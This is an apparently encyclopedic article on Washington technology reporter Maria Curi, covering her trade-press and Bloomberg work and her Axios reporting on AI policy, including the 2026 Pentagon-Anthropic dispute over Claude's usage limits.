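# Maria Curi: career and reporting on technology policy in Washington

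## Education and reporting jobs before Axios

Maria Curi is a journalist in Washington who covers technology policy for the news company Axios, focusing on how governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence deal with each other. Her Axios staff page, *Maria Curi*, lists her as the author of AI+ Government, a weekly newsletter on how governments regulate and use AI.

Curi's reporting is useful to people who follow AI policy because some of what the US government and AI companies agree on never appears in a public document, or appears only later, and a reporter who hears of it early may give the first public account. Several of her stories from June 2026 were of this kind. In one, she reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had flown staff to Washington to resolve a dispute with the White House. Her June 18 newsletter was titled "Unwritten AI rules."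 Reporters at the specialist publications where she worked before Axios hired her in February 2023 routinely obtain drafts and talk to the staff who write them.

### University and internships

Most of the public record of Curi's early career comes from two short notices that Chris Roush wrote for Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. Roush published *Curi now covering tech for Bloomberg Government* on February 14, 2022, and *Axios hires Curi to cover tech policy* on February 27, 2023. Both use her fuller name, Maria Cristina Curi, and do little more than summarize her résumé.

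Curi holds a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Iowa, where she worked at the student newspaper. Roush does not name the paper, but it was probably The Daily Iowan, whose front page in March 2018 carried the line "the independent newspaper of the University of Iowa community." She interned at the nonprofit newsroom IowaWatch (the Iowa Center for Public Affairs Journalism), the public radio company American Public Media Group, and Politico, which covers politics and policy from Washington. She also took part in the Politico Journalism Institute, a training program for student journalists.

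Roush gives no dates for any of this, and the only order clear from the notices is that her Politico internship came before her first job as a trade reporter. Stories with her byline from the student paper or IowaWatch are hard to find.

### Inside U.S. Trade and the policy trade press

From Politico, Curi went to Inside U.S. Trade, a daily online news service from Inside Washington Publishers that charges for subscriptions. It is a policy trade publication: a specialist service that sells its reporting to lobbyists, lawyers, companies and officials who follow one policy field. (The word "trade" has two meanings here. A trade publication serves people in a particular line of work, and this one also happens to be about imports and exports.)

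The readers pay because they need the information for their jobs. Bloomberg Government, where Curi later worked, said on its website in 2021 that its content helped "government affairs professionals do their jobs." Companies and associations employ these professionals to deal with officials. A publisher with such customers can do well with a small audience and a narrow subject. David LaRoss, who joined Inside U.S. Trade as a senior editor in 2025, had previously written for Inside EPA and Inside OSHA, according to the staff biography *David LaRoss*. Those two publications are named after the federal agencies for the environment and workplace safety.

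Trade reporters cover a policy while its text can still change. They report on drafts circulating in a committee, rules an agency has proposed but not adopted, and the advice a senator is getting from staff. General news outlets tend to take up a policy later, when a president signs it or a judge blocks it. One Inside Trade item described a possible Senate vote on extending two expired trade preference programs. The deal depended on one senator, and Inside Trade reported that the senator's staff was recommending support. Another item cited unnamed sources who said the United States and Brazil planned to announce a limited trade agreement the following week. An importer's lawyer might well want both stories the day they were published, though few general readers would miss them.

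The trade beat includes more technology policy than its name suggests. Brett Fortnam, who has been at Inside U.S. Trade since 2014, has covered rules on cross-border data transfers, the fight at the World Trade Organization over duties on e-commerce, disputes with China over forced technology transfer, and the Commerce Department's changes to export controls, according to the biography *Brett Fortnam*. Export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, have since become one of the main tools of US policy on advanced AI chips.

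Roush does not say which of these subjects Curi covered, and her stories for Inside U.S. Trade are hard to find, so it is unclear whether she specialized in export controls before she covered AI policy. Her newsroom did routinely report on Commerce Department rules.

### Cybersecurity and telecommunications at Bloomberg Law

Curi worked at Bloomberg Law, a legal news and research service, from 2021, according to Roush. She covered cybersecurity and telecommunications, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks. Her stories from that first year are also hard to find, but the FCC's work at the time gives a fair idea of her beat.

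Much of the beat is procedure. The FCC usually publishes a proposed rule with a list of questions, companies and advocacy groups file comments, and the commissioners vote on a final version, which may differ a good deal from the proposal. *FCC Proposes New Robocall Mitigation Regulations on Gateway Providers* (2021), a newsletter article by the law firm Wiley, describes a proposal from autumn 2021 on illegal robocalls from abroad. It applied to gateway providers, the phone companies that bring foreign calls into the US network. The FCC asked whether these companies should have to block calls once its Enforcement Bureau had notified them of suspicious traffic, whether they should investigate first or block at once, and how much discretion they should have. Phone companies could gain or lose money depending on the answers, and a reporter on the beat reads the comments to find out who wants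 which rules.

The FCC now also handles some AI policy. It has since proposed its first rules on AI-generated robocalls and robotexts, as the Benton Institute noted in *Level of Government*.

Another part of the telecommunications beat has a counterpart in AI policy. On March 12, 2021, possibly before Curi joined Bloomberg Law, the FCC released a list of equipment and services that it considered a security threat. The Pentagon can similarly name a supplier as a danger to national security without a trial or a new statute. This supply chain risk designation restricts military contractors' use of the supplier. Curi reported on a dispute over that power in 2026.

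Cybersecurity rules move at least as slowly. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and four years later the rule to carry it out had not taken effect. *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026), a Bloomberg Government story published long after Curi had left, covered a two-hour town hall that the federal cybersecurity agency held on the proposal. About 250 people attended. Roughly a dozen speakers, from local government and from industries such as health care and construction, raised objections, including that companies would have to report the same incident under overlapping rules. The meeting mattered more to hospital lawyers than to general newspaper readers, because the rule's final wording decides what hospitals must report.

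### Technology legislation at Bloomberg Government

In February 2022 Curi moved to the technology beat at Bloomberg Government, a sister service that concentrates on Congress and federal agencies. Roush reported the move at the time but left it out of the notice of her hiring by Axios a year later, writing only that she had covered cybersecurity and telecommunications at Bloomberg Law since 2021. The earlier notice is more reliable, because Bloomberg Government published her stories on technology bills in 2022. The omission is understandable, since the two services shared her work. *Tech Companies Couldn't Force Arbitration Under Draft Bill (2)*, for example, appears on both under the same headline.

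That article is a good example of trade reporting. Congress had been trying for years to pass a federal privacy law, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was showing her draft to other lawmakers and interest groups. Bloomberg Government obtained a copy. It published the first version of the story shortly before 10 p.m. Eastern time on June 1, 2022, and an expanded one the next afternoon.

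Curi led with arbitration. Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Cantwell's draft would let customers go to court anyway if they had suffered a "substantial privacy harm", which it defined as damage worth $1,000 or more, or certain physical and mental harm. Cantwell and the committee's senior Republican, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, had already agreed that individuals should be able to sue companies over privacy violations, which lawyers call a private right of action, but their talks had then faltered over arbitration.

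Curi got that account of the talks from "a source familiar with the discussions," one of several anonymous sources in the story. Two people told her that Wicker and the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had agreed on a rival draft. An industry source predicted that companies would settle lawsuits out of fear of litigation. That source spoke "on background," which generally means that the reporter may use the information but not the name. People in the middle of a negotiation often won't talk to reporters if they will be named.

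Readers cannot judge the motives of unnamed sources. The source on the Cantwell talks gave a hint, though, by also arguing that arbitration is confidential and tends to favor companies, which was the argument for Cantwell's provision. Curi cited named sources as well. Alan Butler, who ran the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, thought that arbitration should not keep a bill from passing and that money for enforcement mattered more. Jeff Joseph, the president of a software industry association, found Cantwell's definition of harm nearly reasonable but did not want to create "new revenue streams for trial attorneys." Wicker's office did not respond to repeated requests for comment.

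On Friday, June 3, Wicker and the two House leaders, Democrat Frank Pallone and Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, released the rival draft that Curi's anonymous sources had described, which let readers check part of what the sources had told her. The law firm Wilson Sonsini covered both texts six days later in its *Privacy Legislation Update* (2022).

Curi reported the release in *Bipartisan Draft Bill Would Fortify Children's Data Privacy (3)*. The new draft would bar companies from targeting ads at anyone aged 17 or younger and from passing on the data of 13- to 17-year-olds without their express consent. It would also set up a youth privacy division at the Federal Trade Commission. Much of her story compares the draft with Cantwell's text. The three leaders would let people sue only once the law had been in effect for four years, while Cantwell wanted that right "on day one." Their ban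 on enforcing arbitration clauses would cover only minors. Both texts used the phrase "duty of loyalty," but in the joint draft it meant collecting no more data than a service needs, while in Cantwell's it was a broad placeholder against deceptive or harmful data practices.

She gave the disagreement this much space because any Senate bill had to go through Cantwell's committee, and she wrote that the lack of support endangered both the bill's introduction and its passage. The bill was introduced anyway. As The Record later recounted, the House committee approved a privacy bill led by McMorris Rodgers by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill never reached the House floor, however, and in September Speaker Nancy Pelosi publicly objected that it would undermine California's own privacy law. Curi's June stories had mentioned state law mainly as a reason companies wanted a single national standard.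 Whether federal law should override state law has since become an ongoing dispute over AI bills too.

Her other subject at Bloomberg Government was competition. In *Tech Antitrust Bill Stokes Content-Moderation Worries (Correct)* she covered the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, Senator Amy Klobuchar's bill to stop companies such as Google and Amazon from favoring their own products on their platforms, such as by ranking them first in search results. The story is undated, but it came after the Senate Judiciary Committee voted for the bill, in January 2022 according to *Amy Klobuchar isn't done with antitrust reform* (Feiner, 2024).

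The companies argued that limiting their power to demote or remove other businesses would also make it harder to remove harmful content. Curi canvassed senators to see whether the argument was working, and nearly all of them spoke on the record or had already made their position known. Alex Padilla of California had voted for the bill in committee but wanted a definition of "preferencing" and worried about "inadvertently facilitating hate speech." Cory Booker and Mark Warner had cosponsored the bill but now had concerns. Cantwell, whose state is home to Amazon, was undecided. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, brought up rural people who shop online.

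Outside Congress, Free Press, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large platforms, shared the worry about content moderation. Luther Lowe, a policy executive at Yelp, called it "an imaginary fear" peddled by people who had made millions at Google. Opinion was therefore not divided simply between industry and its critics.

The only anonymous source, a senior House aide, said that these fears were not spreading in the House and that major changes to the bill were unlikely. Klobuchar was also confident, and said that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had "pledged" to find time for a vote. But the bill lost momentum in the months after the committee vote, as Feiner recounts, and Congress settled for two smaller changes that year. One let state attorneys general choose the court for their antitrust suits, and the other raised merger filing fees.

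## Covering technology policy at Axios from 2023 to early 2026

In February 2023, Axios hired Curi to write for a newsletter it had not yet launched. The public relations agency Matter reported that she would help start it and would be based on Capitol Hill.

Axios had begun charging for newsletters only a year earlier, in early 2022, when it opened Axios Pro with five newsletters on dealmaking and venture capital. Later that year it planned three more on policy, Roush reported in *Axios plans policy newsletters for tech, health care and energy*. One newsletter cost $599 a year and all of them together $2,499, according to Digiday's *Axios Pro generated $2 million in 2022*, which put the number of paying subscribers at more than 3,000. That figure predates the technology newsletter, so it is little guide to how many people read Curi. At those prices, her readers were probably much the same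 lobbyists, lawyers and officials she had written for at Bloomberg.

### Axios Pro Tech Policy

Axios sent out a preview of its tech policy newsletter on March 15, 2023, and the first regular issue on March 27. Curi wrote the newsletter with Ashley Gold, whose staff page now lists her as Axios's senior tech policy reporter. They wrote as "we" and referred to themselves by first name, so readers can often tell who wrote which story. Gold wrote the main story in both issues, on the poor prospects for antitrust bills and on Congress's interest in online content. Curi wrote the second item in the preview, about a survey on internet access.

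Her item follows the Axios format, which the company calls Smart Brevity. Axios HQ's *Understanding Smart Brevity* describes short paragraphs and bullet points under bold labels, with "What's new" and "Why it matters" always first. Curi reported that nearly half of the 1,000 consumers surveyed thought the federal government was responsible for fair access to the internet, while 18% thought the companies were. Under "Why it matters" she wrote about the billions of dollars Congress had spent on getting people online. Under "Between the lines" she warned that the results were "clearly helpful to tech and telecom companies." Amdocs, the firm behind the survey, had given her the research exclusively, and it had an interest in the results because it sells software to those companies.

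*How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity* (2022) reports that people spend an average of 26 seconds on an article, according to Axios's own research. Stories written for such readers have little room for the clause-by-clause comparisons of bills that Curi had written at Bloomberg Government.

During Congress's August recess, the newsletter for paying subscribers dropped to one issue a week, on Wednesdays in 2024 and Thursdays in 2025, with extra emails when news broke. One issue a month was devoted to job changes. The July 2024 list included the first ten hires for the Department of Homeland Security's new AI Corps and a former aide to Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign who had joined Meta. The April 2025 list included Ajit Pai, a former FCC chair, who was taking over the wireless industry's trade association.

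In July 2023, Axios published Curi's guide to Republican staff working on AI, which met the same need. Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted any AI law to have support from both parties, and the guide listed the Republican aides who would be writing it. The newsletter had already profiled their Democratic counterparts.

### From the Senate to state agencies

The newsletter covered the Kids Online Safety Act from its first issue, in which several lawmakers named the bill as a priority. On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed it 91 to 3, in a package with an update to children's privacy law. Axios' *Senate easily passes kids online safety package* (2024) called it the most substantial tech regulation to get through the Senate in years, but reported that it faced trouble in the House. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the bill, had concerns about its "duty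 of care," which would make platforms take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scroll. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did not support the bill, and civil liberties groups thought it would lead to censorship.

The House objections mattered more than the Senate margin. The Senate's bill never became law, and almost two years passed before the House approved its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. That package contains a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care, and key senators gave it little chance in that form, as Axios reported in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

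Curi also covered federal purchasing. On September 17, 2025, Axios was the first to report that Scale AI, best known for labeling the data used to train AI models, had signed a five-year contract with the Defense Department. *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) gave the contract's value as a "$100 million ceiling," the most the department can spend under it. The first project was worth $40.7 million.

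The same day, Curi interviewed the company's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, who was also due to speak at an Axios conference in Washington. It was his first public interview in the job. Meta had bought 49% of Scale AI in June and hired away its founder. Layoffs followed in July, and some big partners were reportedly pulling back. Droege had good reason to want a story about a large new contract, and Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) included the bad news alongside his "positive picture" of the company. The contract did prove to be more than publicity. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised its ceiling to $500 million because demand had outgrown the original, according to a post on the company's own blog, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026). A Scale AI executive told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first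 contract.

In November 2025 Curi reported that Maryland would use Anthropic's Claude in several state agencies. Chatbots would help residents apply for food aid, Medicaid and temporary cash assistance, and caseworkers would use Claude to check who was eligible. A second company, Percepta, would speed up housing permits. The governor's office gave Axios the announcement early, and *Maryland taps AI for housing and government benefits* (2025) was labeled "Exclusive," but Axios was ahead by hours at most, because the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped pay for the project, published the official version the same day. Curi also included political context that a governor's press release would leave out. Wes Moore was running for reelection amid talk of a presidential campaign, and Democrats had just done well in elections by talking about affordability.

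### The move to AI+ Government

By then Axios had ended the paid newsletter. On August 4, 2025, it told subscribers that it was removing the paywall from its policy coverage. The media reporter Oliver Darcy, in *Axios' Quiet Retreat* (2025), saw this as a setback in the company's attempt to make money from insider information in Washington. In the last issue, on August 28, Axios told readers how to ask about refunds and promised Friday coverage of AI policy from "Ashley and Maria."

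That became AI+ Government, which Gold and Curi launched on September 12, 2025. The paid newsletter had covered antitrust, broadband and privacy as well as AI, mostly from Washington. The new one was free and weekly, and it dealt only with AI but covered more places, including state capitals, Brussels and Beijing. Gold and Curi also wanted to write about people outside the policy world, such as workers who might lose their jobs and parents worried about deepfakes. One of their listed topics, "Personnel is policy," matched the theme of the old job lists. Mackenzie Weinger and David Nather stayed on as editors.

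Gold had both exclusives in the first edition, interviews with Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy. Clark discussed the company's plan to double its Washington staff. Kratsios said he was "personally most excited" about a program to export American AI, which an executive order from President Trump required the Commerce Department to set up.

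### Trouble at the Commerce Department

The *AI+ Government* edition of October 17, 2025 led with firings at the Commerce Department during the government shutdown and the damage they might do to Trump's plans for AI. A budget office filing put the layoffs across the department at about 600. A Commerce official told Axios that the number was closer to 440 but could not explain the difference. A judge had temporarily blocked the firings that week.

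Anonymous sources close to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave new details about the cuts. They said the agency had lost people who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' questions about the rules, and that the administration might use AI for some technical work instead. An industry source expected the cuts to be permanent.

The case was weaker for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the story also covered. It had lost fewer than 40 people, from two programs that help manufacturers and other businesses, and Trump's budget had already proposed closing both. The story does not specify whether Gold or Curi spoke to the sources. Curi's only credited item in that edition is a line about the postponement of an AI event with the Treasury secretary.

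Later events supported the worry about the export bureau. In January 2026 two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill to let it hire 25 technical experts. In April Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described staff attrition and licensing delays there as a threat to Trump's goal of selling more chips abroad. The October firings were not necessarily to blame, since the bureau had also taken on much new work.

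A week after the firings story, Curi and Gold reported on the exports program that Kratsios had praised. The program would help companies sell complete packages of American AI, from chips to software, and companies had expected details of the launch that week. Instead, they got a press release on a Tuesday night with a list of questions attached. Insiders called the rollout "chaotic," and one industry source found it "extremely underwhelming," according to the *AI+ Government* edition of October 24, 2025. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology companies, said on the record that the administration was leaving too much for industry to work out. Officials at the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency in charge, replied that companies had asked to comment first.

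The two reporters also noticed that the questions had not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the 30-day comment period had not started. The International Trade Administration published them four days later.

The program recovered from its slow start. It drew 78 applications during the submission window from April 1 to June 30, 2026, three times what officials had expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies and renamed the program American SI Exports, where "SI" stands for super intelligence, as Stan wrote in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The October sources were right about the confusion, but it did not put many companies off. Hoefer had said at the time that "the appetite is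 there."

### The Jeffries letter and the draft chip rule

Curi's lead story in the first edition of 2026, on January 9, began with a letter from eleven advocacy groups to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The groups, which gave Curi the letter first, complained that the leaders of his new commission on AI policy were too close to the big technology companies. They wanted Democrats to break with Trump's deregulation before the midterm elections.

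She used the letter to report on a wider argument among Democrats about whether to campaign against the technology industry or court it. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, told her that it was focused on getting a federal standard for AI through Congress. An adviser to a progressive House member said that many Democrats in Congress saw AI and affordability as winning issues. A Democratic staffer, also anonymous, warned that simply condemning data centers was also politically risky. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, one of the groups behind the letter, thought the message to voters was simple, because they "don't like subsidizing rich people."

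The story includes no reply from Jeffries, and it is unclear whether he ever replied to the groups. Curi kept covering the subject, and her Axios staff page lists a May 29, 2026, newsletter titled "Progressives vs. AI."

In early March the Commerce Department was working on a rule that would require US permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, to any country. Bloomberg broke the news in *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), and cautioned that the rule might change substantially or never be issued. A senior White House official told Curi that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas."

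That description was hard to reconcile with what another source told Axios. The draft was 129 pages long and was the export bureau's sixth version. It had already left the Commerce Department, a step that required Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature, and gone to the White House budget office, which had until the following Thursday to return other agencies' comments. *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, published on March 5, credits Bloomberg with the first report and quotes an industry source who called the draft "diffusion 2.0," after the Biden administration's chip rule, which Trump had rescinded. The shorter version in the next day's *AI+ Government* omits the credit and the quote, but it names Curi as the reporter who spoke to the White House. It was the third item in that edition, below Gold's story on Republican state legislators whose AI bills the White House opposed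 and an item on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

All of Curi's sources on the draft were anonymous, and the senior official may well have been talking to her to stop it. The official's view prevailed when the Commerce Department withdrew the draft on Friday, March 13, a day after the budget office's deadline. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who had seen a copy, reported that it might have required countries wanting 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration, which Curi had described a week earlier.

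The department did issue a narrower chip rule in November 2026. The rule restricts sales to outside data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The department was responding to a later scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, as Dille reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

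## Reporting on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, February and March 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model running on the US military's classified networks. The military used it partly through the software firm Palantir. Anthropic also had its own contract with the Defense Department, signed in the summer of 2025 and worth up to $200 million.

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic was willing to loosen its terms but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. Pentagon officials said mass surveillance was already illegal, both limits had gray areas, and the military could not clear individual uses with a supplier.

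Anthropic thought the law was too weak to rely on. The *Axios AM* newsletter of February 16, 2026, quoted an unnamed Anthropic official, who pointed out that the Pentagon is already allowed to collect anything people post publicly. It never had enough staff to read all those posts, but AI can read them.

The Pentagon's strongest threat was a supply chain risk designation, which would keep Claude out of military systems and contractors' work for the military. The usual targets are companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

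### The first threats

Axios published its first story about a possible break on the weekend of February 14 and 15. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* attributed the threat to one source, "a senior administration official," who said that "everything's on the table," including ending the relationship. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to national security work. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Business Recorder's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute, Axios reports* (2026). It is uncertain whether Curi worked on the Axios story.

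Curi shared the byline on the next story with Dave Lawler and Mike Allen. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, published on February 16, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was "close" to designating the company. Their source, "a senior Pentagon official," promised to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this." Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said on the record only that the relationship was under review. Anthropic said it was having "productive conversations, in good faith."

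The story opened by saying that anyone who wanted to do business with the military would have to cut ties with Anthropic. Further down, it gave a narrower version: contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. The difference mattered a great deal to Anthropic. With $14 billion in annual revenue, it could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, but it said eight of the ten biggest US companies used Claude.

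Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) that Hegseth later announced the broad version, barring contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic said publicly that Hegseth had no legal authority for this, and that a designation could cover only Claude's use in military contracts. By mid-March, Axios was describing the designation in nearly those terms. The February story would have been better with a procurement lawyer's view of how much the Pentagon could do.

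### From the deadline to the designation

On February 23, *Axios AM* carried a scoop by Lawler and Curi that Hegseth had summoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to the Pentagon for the next morning. "This is not a friendly meeting," a senior Defense official told them.

Lawler and Curi also reported on the meeting in *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. If Amodei did not give way by Friday evening, Hegseth would either designate the company or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to the military and the other treated it as essential.

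A senior Defense official described the meeting as "not warm and fuzzy at all," while another source called it "cordial." Anthropic's spokesperson said that Amodei had thanked Hegseth for his service and that talks would continue. The Associated Press's *Hegseth Warns Anthropic to Let Military Use the Company's AI* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also reported the ultimatum that day, citing unnamed people.

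*Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic*, published on February 25 by Lawler, Curi and Colin Demarest, was the best-sourced story of the series. It cited two people with knowledge of the conversations who said the Pentagon had asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. A Lockheed spokesperson confirmed the inquiry and said it preceded "a potential supply chain risk declaration." Boeing's defense division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic. An unnamed Boeing executive said the company had once sought a partnership and found Anthropic "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry." Anthropic did not comment on the possible designation.

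The reporters thought the inquiry made a designation more likely than use of the Defense Production Act, but warned that it might be brinkmanship. They also misdated the senior official's remark about making Anthropic "pay a price," placing it "earlier this week" although Axios had published it nine days before.

Amodei turned down the Pentagon's final offer on Thursday, February 26. Curi and Lawler reported the refusal. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, reposted their story on X and commented that Amodei "is a liar and has a God-complex," *Axios AM* reported the next morning. On Friday NPR interviewed Curi about the dispute for *What to know about the showdown* (2026).

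In a public post that afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just after the deadline, Hegseth announced the designation on X. Axios reported in *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, citing "a source familiar", that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal just as Hegseth posted. The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, such as their location, web browsing and financial information bought from data brokers.

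Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court. Axios added this to the top of the story but left in an older line saying the company had not yet decided. It is unclear whether Curi wrote the story, but the *Axios AM* newsletter of February 28 credits Lawler and Curi with the news that the two sides were still talking on Friday evening. Late that night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, with red lines similar to Anthropic's.

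### What later documents confirmed

Axios's February 27 headline ran a few days before the Pentagon's action was formal. Days later, Amodei still said that "all we've seen are tweets," according to Semafor's *Anthropic says yet to hear about US government blacklisting* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a September federal appeals court opinion that gives the full sequence. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, Anthropic received notice by email on March 4, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days. The opinion also confirms the February 24 meeting and the Friday deadline, and the 180 days match the six-month wind-down that Axios had reported.

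Hegseth also had to notify Congress. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) quoted from the notice, which Bloomberg Government had obtained. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's products presented "a significant supply chain risk" and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." His reason was that Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its products created national security risks.

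Axios's sources had correctly predicted what the Pentagon would do, but they gave punishment as the reason, while the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, and in August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

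On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael wrote in an email that "we are very close here" to an agreement on language. The next day he posted that there was no active negotiation. Anthropic included the email in a court filing. *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*, an Axios column of March 26, cited it alongside his post. Curi has a "contributed reporting" credit on the column, not a byline. The email makes it easier to believe the source who said that Michael was still offering a deal as Hegseth announced the designation.

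Axios's list of stories for March 4 includes a scoop of Curi's own, that the White House doubted the two sides would reconcile. It also includes a story she wrote with Demarest and Gold about how the ban might weaken the military's AI lead over China. The White House's doubts proved more accurate than Michael's email. Later that month, Curi reported another scoop in *Axios AM*, that the White House was preparing an executive order to remove Claude from the government.

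### The Maduro claim

The story from the weekend of February 14 also included an accusation that Axios could not confirm or refute. In January, US forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether Claude had been used in the operation. According to the official, the question implied disapproval, because "people were shot."

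Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters." Hegseth repeated the accusation to Amodei on February 24, and Amodei denied it again.

Axios did not explain how the official knew about the conversation. Palantir was the only other party to it, and none of these Axios stories includes a comment from Palantir. The accusation also depends partly on tone, which two people can easily hear differently. Anthropic's denial does not entirely rule out that someone asked about the raid in a technical discussion and someone at Palantir took it as a complaint. This is a guess, but it would explain why both sides were so sure.

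Lawler and Curi printed the denial alongside the claim, but other coverage did not always do so. In the Fortune article *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*, Gioino (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic's contract was in doubt after the company "reportedly raised concerns" about the raid. On February 28, *Axios AM* went further than Axios's evidence when it described the dispute as "touched off by Claude's use" in Venezuela, since Axios reporters had written of months of contentious negotiations. Lawler and Curi had described the raid's role better on February 19, when they wrote that it "deepened tensions." Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, instead traced the conflict to changes in the software the Pentagon uses.

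### Why officials threaten anonymously

Axios attributed the threats to a senior administration official, a senior Pentagon official and a senior Defense official, but these may have been fewer than three people. Axios called the official who promised to make Anthropic "pay a price" a "Pentagon" official on February 16 and a "Defense" official on February 25.

An anonymous threat pressures a company without committing the government to anything. Parnell could say the relationship was under review while a colleague talked of punishment, and if Hegseth had changed his mind, nobody would have had to retract a public statement.

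The threat in the press also reached OpenAI, Google and xAI, which were discussing the same "all lawful" terms with the Pentagon and could read what might happen if they refused. In *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, the February 19 story by Lawler and Curi, someone involved acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. A source for the February 16 story had already said that senior defense officials "embraced the opportunity to pick a public fight."

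Officials could also use the press to make Anthropic look isolated. One said that a rival lab had already accepted the terms and that the other two would follow. Lawler and Curi checked with people familiar with the talks, who said this was much less certain. A source identified the first lab as xAI, which did not respond. OpenAI said that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, and Google declined to comment. Such checking is the best protection reporters have against being used, but it is harder with a private conversation like the one about Maduro.

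The officials' remarks also showed that Amodei had bargaining power. They conceded that rival models "are just behind" for specialized government work, and before the February 24 meeting one said of Anthropic that "we need them and we need them now."

Axios was right to publish the threats. A senior official's threat against a company is news whether or not the official means it, and the Pentagon carried this one out within two weeks. The Maduro claim needed more support because it was an official's account of what somebody else had said, and that support never emerged.

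### Procurement as AI policy

The *AI+ Government* edition of March 13, 2026, led with the argument that the Pentagon was making AI policy through procurement. The Defense Department is the federal government's largest buyer of technology, so its contract conditions could become rules in practice, even outside the military, while lawmakers were still debating rules for AI. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Gold that the government was "trying to jam a lot of policy" into its dealings with AI companies. Curi's credited item in the edition is about the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

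The best evidence for the argument was draft guidance from the General Services Administration that would add "all lawful uses" language to procurement guidelines. If adopted, it would extend the Pentagon's demand well beyond the Pentagon. The newsletter also reported that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts with Anthropic. That number came from Anthropic's lawyer, who was asking a court for relief, and it is better evidence of how much the designation could hurt one company than of a new rule for the industry. Microsoft, which also went to court, argued that without relief, technology companies would have to change their products and contracts immediately.

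OpenAI's agreement is a problem for the argument because, if the Pentagon accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's, then "all lawful purposes" was negotiable, at least with a company it wanted to work with. The newsletter also cautioned that the Pentagon was on "questionable legal ground."

The designation still stands under one of its two legal bases, which the appeals court in Washington upheld by 2 to 1 on September 25, and as of November 20 the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

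## Reporting on the White House and AI companies since spring 2026, and her present role

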